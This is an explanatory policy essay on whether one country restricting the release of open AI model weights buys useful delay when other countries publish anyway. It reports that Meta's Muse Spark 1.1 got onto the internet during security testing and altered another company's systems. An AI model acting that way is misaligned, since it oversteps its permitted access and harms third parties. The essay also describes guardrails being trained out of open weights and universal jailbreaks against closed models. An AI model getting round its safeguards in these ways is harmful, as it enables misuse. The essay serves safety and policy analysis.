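# Whether a National Restriction on Releasing AI Model Weights Is Worth Its Cost When Other Countries Do Not Join

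## The case for delaying a weight release when other countries will not

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a program that performs many mathematical operations on what the user types. The model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. The output is meaningless until the model is trained, which involves feeding it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US Commerce Department export rule, describes the finished weights as valuable intellectual property. Outsiders can often read about a model's architecture and code, or reverse-engineer them, but producing new weights requires a new training run, which for the most capable models takes a large cluster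 of specialized chips.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access (a closed model), or post them for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight model). Open weights let small companies adapt a model cheaply and let outside researchers examine it. The most capable models at any given time, called the frontier, are currently closed, and open-weight models trail them by some months.

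Under a national restriction, a government worried about what strangers might do with a very capable model forbids its own developers to publish the weights, or makes them wait. The restriction does not bind developers in other countries. A holdout is a country that has capable developers but no matching rule. Whether the restriction is still worth having when there are holdouts depends first on the effects of publishing the weights.

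### Why publication is final

When the developer of a closed model discovers a problem, it can patch the model, cut off an account or take the service down. None of these measures works on weights that thousands of people have copied. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out. This can happen even when a developer limits who receives them. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week somebody had leaked it online.

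Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and these no longer apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, and anyone who holds the weights can train them out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that small teams can do this cheaply, and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it sometimes takes minutes. MacCarthy also reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its guardrails, how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. Because an answer can fall far short of a working method, the example shows that the refusals were gone but shows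 little about how much the model helped.

Some developers add few safeguards. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with possible weapons uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

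Closed models are not fully secure. The same article reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests) in two leading closed models. But the developers of closed models can respond to such problems after release, while a developer who publishes weights can take precautions only beforehand, which is why so much of the argument is about timing.

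### The objection that others will publish anyway

The usual objection is that if an American developer may not publish a model, and a Chinese developer publishes an equal one a few months later, everyone who wanted to misuse the model can do so anyway, and the American developer has lost users for nothing. The objection concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Once an equal foreign model is out, releasing a domestic one adds almost no risk.

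Critics often make two related complaints alongside it. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, was writing about a ban on Chinese weights that are already public. He says people share them "globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. An August 2026 essay in Just Security treats the proposal to restrict American open-weight releases as a reflex of a government that has become good at economic coercion and neglects the rest. The essay grants that export controls delay competitors but says they don't build industries.

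MacCarthy replies to Peng that a ban can still do some good even if some people evade it. He thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these. Countries ban guns and child sexual abuse material knowing that some criminals will get them regardless. This argument is fair for ordinary users and opportunists, but much weaker for a determined group abroad that needs only one copy. MacCarthy more or less concedes this when he writes that the real enforcement problem is offshore. His remedy is cooperation with China, which amounts to asking a country that has not joined the restriction to join it.

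The other reply, which matters most here, accepts that the foreign model is coming but holds that the months before it arrives are valuable because defenders can use them to fix software or prepare for an outbreak. The marginal risk of a domestic release is not near zero until the foreign model is out, even if it may be afterward. The argument depends on two conditions, either of which can fail: the restriction has to delay the date when the ability becomes openly available, and somebody has to do something useful with the extra time.

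The lag is the time from the first closed model with some dangerous ability to the first open-weight model that matches it. The delay gained is the time a restriction adds to that lag. Suppose the first closed model reaches the ability in January, a domestic developer would publish an open-weight equal in June, and a foreign developer will publish one in September. The lag is five months without a restriction and eight months with it, so the delay gained is three months. If the foreign developer were going to publish in May instead, the lag would be four months either way and the restriction would add no delay.

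### Toner's adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the best-known case for using the time a delay provides in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts from an argument common in AI safety circles. AI is improving at coding and scientific research, and at some point this could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people in the world would try, and society cannot now reliably stop them. A single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this argument except its conclusion, that the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models out of general circulation.

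Her reason is that although training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, the cost of matching a given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an early case. Training it took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Taken at face value, those figures imply a roughly threefold fall each year, though they are only two data points and the second is a vendor's claim. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Better chips and training algorithms push the price down, and so can distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner's rule of thumb is that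 a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later.

Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, such as how close the leading developers are to human-level AI. It stays manageable because only a few companies can afford such systems at any one time. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid, and the number of people who can reach that level keeps growing. She thinks chip export controls, for example, are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

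She thinks permanent denial fails because misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive and less effective every year. Bernardi and colleagues reach much the same view of AI. They argue that rules aimed at an absolute level of capability would apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps one day to individual citizens, which they call both impractical and undesirable.

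Many supporters of open models end their argument there, but the danger remains, so Toner proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time for society to prepare for what it can see attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast the capability and ends when it is widely available, so it can be longer than the lag.

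There are two ways to lengthen the time between recognising a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. One is to recognise the danger earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. The other is to delay wide availability, for which Toner supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts". She values the existing pattern, in which developers keep frontier models private and open equivalents appear months or years later.

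This is the strongest support Toner's essay offers for a national restriction. She argues that a longer buffer is good but does not examine whether one country acting alone can lengthen it.

### The stricter position

Toner was responding in part to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. By her account, they want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips to stop them from spreading, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards into the models. They present this as a measure against terrorists, separate from their proposals about rivalry between great powers.

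On that view, a delay of a few months achieves little. If one attack could kill millions, the policy fails on the day the weights become public, whatever defenders did beforehand. Toner agrees that anyone who wants to deny access forever has few options besides those in the paper, but she doubts that they would work for longer than a couple of years and thinks that a serious attempt would do real damage to freedom. A supporter of the strict view could answer that intrusive controls are still better than mass death. The dispute then depends on how well adaptation can protect people, which differs a good deal between hacking and biology.

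The camps may be closer in practice. When Toner presses self-described advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want something like a delay of a year or two in open releases, plus time for defenders to prepare. They also tend to expect very fast progress and to worry about AI systems escaping human control. Her argument does not cover loss of control, and she says she is less hopeful about adapting to it.

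### What the time is for

Bernardi and colleagues sort the ways a society might use a buffer. They trace harm along a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. A restriction on weights acts on the second link. Adaptation acts on the later links, and the paper divides it into avoiding, defending and remedying. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making staff names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff, installing tools that flag suspicious messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft through measures such as planting false documents among the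 real ones in advance. None of these measures depends on who published the model, so they remain useful after a holdout country releases its own.

They take time, though, and Toner acknowledges that there may be too little. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even with one threat at a time, the buffer could be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer for that ability. Operators of power and water systems might be unable to overhaul their security reasonably quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly argues in The Next Web that hospitals cannot match a ransomware gang's ability to change tactics in a week.

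Some optimists argue from the gap between open and closed models that defenders with frontier models will always outmatch attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one of several uses of the buffer. Someone still has to deploy the better model in the places that need protecting.

### The law in December 2026

The United States came closest to a general rule on weights with its export rule of January 2025, which required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for trusted recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded open-weight models, following what it called its general practice, so a developer might have needed a licence to store weights in a foreign data centre but not to publish them. The official reasoning was still close to Toner's. Spreading advanced AI in stages would,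 among other benefits, give time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights spread worldwide.

The government never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, found that the rule was still formally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign access to advanced chips, formally rescinded the earlier rule in November 2026.

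The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, which follows an executive order of June 2026. It has not published the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on American media, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as something outsiders could not determine. The exemption therefore looks likely but could change.

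MacCarthy thinks exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would escape the review under the reported terms. The scheme also has little influence over foreign developers because it relies on voluntary cooperation. The consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of advanced Chinese open models. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while calling for human control of AI. Graham Webster of Stanford says in The Next Web's article that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

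An American restriction on publishing weights would thus go beyond both the 2025 rule and the reported framework. The Commerce Department has shown that it will stretch its powers: in June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two closed models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Restricting publication also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, reads a series of Supreme Court rulings as leaving the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

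## Working out whether a restriction would delay anything

The lag between closed and open models depends on how soon a developer in any country publishes an open model equal to the closed one. A national restriction changes the publication dates of developers in only one country, so a five-month lag does not mean that the restriction would delay open models by five months.

The calculation needs two dates, and both have to be for one named ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Call Td the date when a domestic developer would publish weights with that ability if the law allowed it, and Tf the date when foreign open weights would have it under the restriction. Then:

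delay gained = Tf − Td, or zero if Td is later than Tf

If several domestic developers might publish, Td is the earliest of their dates. Tf is the earliest date among all the holdout countries, so any one of them can end the delay.

The illustrations below use invented dates, in months after the first closed model with the ability.

| Illustration | Domestic open weights (Td) | Foreign open weights (Tf) | Lag without the restriction | Lag with it | Delay gained |
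|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early domestic release | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 months |
| Late domestic release | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| No domestic release | Never | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |

Foreign developers are equally fast in every row, and only the domestic firm's plans differ. If the firm planned an early release, the restriction delays general access to the ability until the foreign model arrives. If it planned a late one, the foreign model has already been out for three months by then, so the restriction blocks the firm's release without protecting anyone. In the last row, the firm only sells access and never planned to publish the weights, so there is no release to delay.

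That last row describes most of the frontier. Even companies that publish weights may keep their best model closed. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta said its October open-weight release was less capable than Muse Wonder, which it had launched earlier the same week.

Nobody knows either date, and putting a best guess for each into the formula can understate the delay. Suppose a domestic release is due in month 5 and the foreign one is equally likely to come in month 3 or month 7. The average foreign date is month 5, which suggests no delay. But the restriction causes no delay if the foreign model comes in month 3 and a two-month delay if it comes in month 7, so the average delay is one month. A government unsure of the dates should therefore expect somewhat more delay than its best guesses imply, provided that the restriction does not itself change the foreign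 date.

### How a restriction can move the foreign date

A restriction might well make the foreign model arrive later, because foreign developers can download American weights, train them further and publish the result, or study them and copy what works. Suppose that in the early-release illustration foreign developers reached month 5 only because they had domestic weights to build on, and would otherwise have needed until month 7. The restriction would then gain a delay of seven months. In that case, an estimate of Tf based on past lags, from years when American firms were publishing freely, would be too low.

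A restriction can also delay foreign developers if it covers older, weaker weights that they use. In the late-release illustration, the domestic firm is at month 8 and foreign developers are at month 5. If the restriction also covered earlier domestic models that the foreign developers were using, it might push them back to month 6, a delay of one month that the simple formula counts as zero. More generally, the delay is the date when the ability becomes openly available under the restriction minus the date when it would have become available without one, whoever publishes it. This gives the same answer as the simple formula when the restriction doesn't affect foreign developers.

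The general rule can also give a negative number, which means the restriction would make the ability available sooner. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert treats the contest between open and closed models as largely a question of who can last financially, and he expects Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first. Many companies and governments want models that they can run themselves. If a restriction removed the American ones, some of those customers would turn to Chinese developers, and the extra money could help those developers release their next model sooner. If it came in month 4 instead of month 5, the restriction would have made the ability available a month earlier. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some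 open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because they give the weights away, which suggests that extra users don't bring in much money.

Neither effect is likely to be large at present. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight models. Of the seven he lists from February 2023 to July 2024, four are Meta's, two come from the French company Mistral and one is Chinese. Of the eleven from December 2024 to August 2026, ten are Chinese and the other is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Withholding Llama could have set foreign developers back when it was the best open model available. A Chinese company has much less reason to start from published American weights if its own are stronger. It can also still learn from published research and from the outputs of closed models, which a restriction on publishing weights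 would not cover.

Lambert also expects that if the United States banned open models above some threshold of computing power, another country would "eventually" train and publish them, and they would enter the American market with less oversight. He reasons that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for large numbers of users. This is a good reason to think that a national ban could only delay their release, but it is little help in estimating the delay, because "eventually" could mean a few weeks or more than a year.

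### American and Chinese open weights in 2026

The United States had no restriction in force during 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The American releases of that year are therefore roughly the ones a restriction could have applied to.

On July 15, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, a large model with 975 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It handles images and audio as well as text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as not the strongest model available, "open or closed". On a public leaderboard where people compare web applications without knowing which model built which, Inkling scored 1257, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2, published the month before, scored 1275.

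Meta's Muse Glimmer is much smaller, at 30 billion parameters by AiSeek's count. Meta has since made the release that MacCarthy worried would escape the government's review. On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms, and named the release Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters and says that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it.

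Meta kept its title for less than seven weeks. On December 1 Amazon published a model called Ergo. The scores below come from a table in Amazon (2026) that compares Ergo with other open-weight models. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took some results from public leaderboards. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE (coding) | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Amazon's private software tasks |
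|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 30.2 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 31.5 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 67.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

Restricting Meta's Muse Spark Open would have gained no time, judging by the twelve measures that Amazon reports. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, beats it on all twelve, and Lambert dates GLM 5.3 to August, two months before Meta's release. Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model, also beats it on all twelve, so China is not the only holdout that matters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra comes last among the open models on every measure. Inkling's maker conceded that better open models already existed when Inkling came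 out.

Ergo is a closer case. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a single index that combines many tests, and its figures are detailed enough to use in the formula. Ergo scores 323. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach that level, around June 9, which is day 0. Amazon published Ergo on day 175, which is Td. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, came out on November 4, so Tf is day 148 at the latest. The delay gained is zero, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 27 days before Ergo. If Amazon had finished Ergo in the middle of October, a restriction might have delayed that level of general ability by about three weeks, assuming that no other foreign model had reached it by then.

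An overall index can also hide a lead in a specific ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first among the open models on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's table, but Ergo leads on FrontierSWE v2 and on all three of Amazon's private tests. On the private test with the longest tasks, Ergo scores 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. For those abilities, a restriction would have gained time until a foreign open model caught up.

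The weight this deserves depends on which tests are more trustworthy. Amazon argues that its private tests are, because it kept their data out of training. Lambert gives this some support, since he thinks Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable closed American developers do. If so, public tests make the Chinese models look a little better than they are, and the real Tf is later than it appears. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses and used the results to promote its own product. A lead on a company's retail and chip-design software is also not obviously dangerous. None of these tests measures hacking or biology directly, and a model could be ordinary at office work but unusually good at one of those.

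On general ability, it is hard to find an American release in 2026 that a restriction would have delayed. There probably was one in 2024. Meta published Llama 3.1 that July, 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, and the next foreign model in Lambert's timeline is DeepSeek V3 in December. A restriction could therefore have caused a delay of up to five months, or less if a foreign model that Lambert left out had matched Llama sooner.

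Hedlin opposes a ban and wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also suggests that the leading closed developers sell others the right to train on their outputs. If the government made that promise and it worked, American open weights would arrive earlier and might retake the lead from Chinese ones. A restriction would then delay models that the government had paid for.

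### Marginal risk as a test for release

A developer can ask much the same question about a single model, without forecasting dates, by measuring how much risk it adds beyond the open weights already available. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it published on August 5, 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They expected someone to try to make the published model as dangerous as possible, so they did so themselves and measured the resulting version's ability in biology and hacking.

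The researchers compared the worst-case gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and with the open-weight models that people could already download. It did less well than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own "High" threshold for dangerous ability in both fields. They concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological ability available in open weights, but did not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, used as its developer had released it, nearly matched the worst-case gpt-oss. The comparison was strict on gpt-oss, since someone could presumably have made the other open models more dangerous too.

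OpenAI found that foreign open-weight models had already nearly matched gpt-oss, so restricting its release would have delayed very little. It might have delayed a small increase in biological capability.

Thinking Machines Lab applied a similar test to Inkling. Its paper, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes the company's own tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, tests by four outside organisations, and a study of how dangerous further training could make the model. The company concluded that Inkling was not likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, though it called such a finding "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make harm easier if it is simpler to run or customise, or if it accepts images and sound where they accept only text, and the company looked at those features separately.

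The test has two other weaknesses. If a model passes, a government can conclude that the delay would be about zero. If it fails, the government still needs a forecast of Tf to estimate whether the delay would be two weeks or a year, because the test only compares the model with those available on the day. The result also depends on the least careful developer, because once one company has published a dangerous model, every later model of the same strength passes.

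If each release is allowed to go slightly beyond the best existing open model, ten releases in a row can all pass and together add a good deal of dangerous ability. A government could guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of a year earlier. But that would bring back the original problem of blocking domestic models whose foreign equivalents have already been released.

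Most of these tests are also run by companies that want to publish their models. Outside testers help, and so does a detailed account of the testing like OpenAI's. Meta's account in its announcement of Muse Spark Open is much shorter, stating that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework.

### Foreign availability in export law

American export law has long dealt with a version of this problem under the name "foreign availability". The idea is that stopping American companies from selling something abroad achieves little if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Software companies made this argument against encryption controls in the 1990s.

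Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations sets out the test for foreign availability of items that the Commerce Department controls on national security grounds. A foreign item must be comparable in quality to the American one, "available-in-fact" to the country the control targets from a source outside the United States, and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Exporters can submit evidence and ask for an assessment. If the department finds foreign availability, it would normally lift the control, but the president can keep it for national security reasons. If the president did so, the Export Administration Act of 1979, the law behind the procedure, as later amended, required him to negotiate with the supplying countries to end the availability. It allowed six months for the negotiations, with a possible extension of twelve.

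The quantity requirement means almost nothing for model weights, because one published copy can supply the world. Quality is harder to judge because, as the Ergo comparison shows, two models can be equal overall but differ in the ability that matters. The availability requirement also fits badly. A country counts as having an item if it produces the item itself, so a closed Chinese model could count as available to China. That makes sense for a control meant to hold back China's military, but much less for a restriction meant to keep an ability from criminals and terrorists, who would gain nothing until somebody published the weights.

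The test covers only what a buyer can get now, so an item that will be available soon does not pass. If a Chinese developer is three months from publishing an equal model, the American control stays in place for those three months, and exporters can ask for its removal once the Chinese weights are out. Applying the test to weights would produce roughly the temporary restriction that a supporter of delay wants.

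The law takes more account of the future when the government is deciding whether to impose a new control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the 1979 act, states that unilateral controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. For emerging technologies, it also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. Under those factors, an imminent foreign release would count against a new control but would not rule one out.

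These provisions would not apply to open weights automatically. The Commerce Department would first have to stop exempting published weights, or Congress would have to write a similar test into a new law. The test would also have to produce results quickly. If a restriction had been blocking Ergo's release in December, and an agency had taken two months to confirm that Kimi K3.1 Pro was its equal, Ergo would have stayed unreleased until early January, while a stronger Chinese model was free to download the whole time.

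## Measuring how far open models trail in general ability

A government that wants to know how much delay a restriction would gain has to forecast when foreign open weights will reach some ability. The main evidence is how long open models have taken to catch up before. Researchers usually work this out by subtraction. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and compare the release dates:

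lag = D − T

D is the day the open model's weights became public, and T is the day the first closed model with that score came out.

Raschka measures the lag with the Progress Index, a common scale for old and new models from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in early December 2026, scores 337, and its weights became public on November 4. Its lag is 64 days, counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach that score.

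Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same model, counting to December 3 instead of November 4. That figure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure measures how long open developers took to reach that level of ability, and is the relevant figure for assessing a restriction.

Even so, 64 days is the shortest lag among the levels that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed. A new open model usually beats the previous best by some margin, so it passes several levels of ability at once. Suppose closed models reach a score of 300 in January, 320 in March and 340 in May, and the best open model jumps from 290 to 340 in July. The lag is two months at 340, four months at 320 and six months at 300. A dangerous ability could appear at any of those levels, so the average lag across all of them is a better guide than the lag at the top score.

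### The estimates

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the period since January. The gap in points was about seven in October and eight in May, but old scores changed between the two editions, so the months are easier to compare than the points. For example, GPT-5's lead over o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was nearly six points in the October data and less than three in the May data.

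A rise from three months to four is also small next to the uncertainty in the scores. In the May data, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a confidence range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Two other scores within that range, 150.0 and 155, would give different lags. At 150.0, Kimi K2.6 would have equaled GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. At 155, the first closed model above it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, and the lag would have been about two and a half months. Because closed models arrive one at a time, a small change in an open model's score can match it to a different closed model and change the lag by months.

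In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) applied the subtraction to a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The analysis calculated a lag for each of the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Recent models had lags of 2 to 3.5 months, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

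Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 points in April 2026, but in yaroslavvb's data from June, the best open model, the newer GLM-5.2, scored only 51. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem. On that index, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Raschka puts the flagship releases at roughly two to six months behind.

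Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to use one set of tests for all years, because developers target the current tests and then move on. They divide the history into three eras, average the results of about four tests that mattered in each, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), came out in September 2024, and an open model matched it 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

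Their method measures the lag from just after a closed developer has made a leap, so it should tend to give longer lags than an average over all releases. The results also depend on which models and tests they picked, and they admit that the choice of models is subjective.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks comes closer to measuring the lag at every level of ability. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 usable measurements. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose owners don't release the questions. Many benchmarks had not tested every important model, so the first model recorded above a threshold might not have been the first to reach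 it. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether it plausibly was, and the researchers overruled some of them.

The two approaches give different lags even for o1-preview. On several of the 17 benchmarks, DeepSeek R1 passed the same thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview did. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

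The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of its standards institute. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Its statistical method comes from school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

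CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. This method lets CAISI compare models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. A few months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

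### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

Some of these estimates cover the same models, so the differences between them must come from the tests and methods.

| Open model | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
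| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | SemiAnalysis (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

Much of the difference probably comes from training for the tests. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles mostly unseen by outsiders, the scores were 46% and 63%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, whereas DeepSeek chose which of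 its own results to publish.

Private tests may exaggerate the lag, though. Testers often run open models through an outside hosting company to keep the developer from seeing the questions, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. And developers of closed models have had some exposure to at least two of the supposedly private benchmarks among the 17, which could have raised their models' scores.

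CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's weights on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found a lag of eight months, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to faulty hosting.

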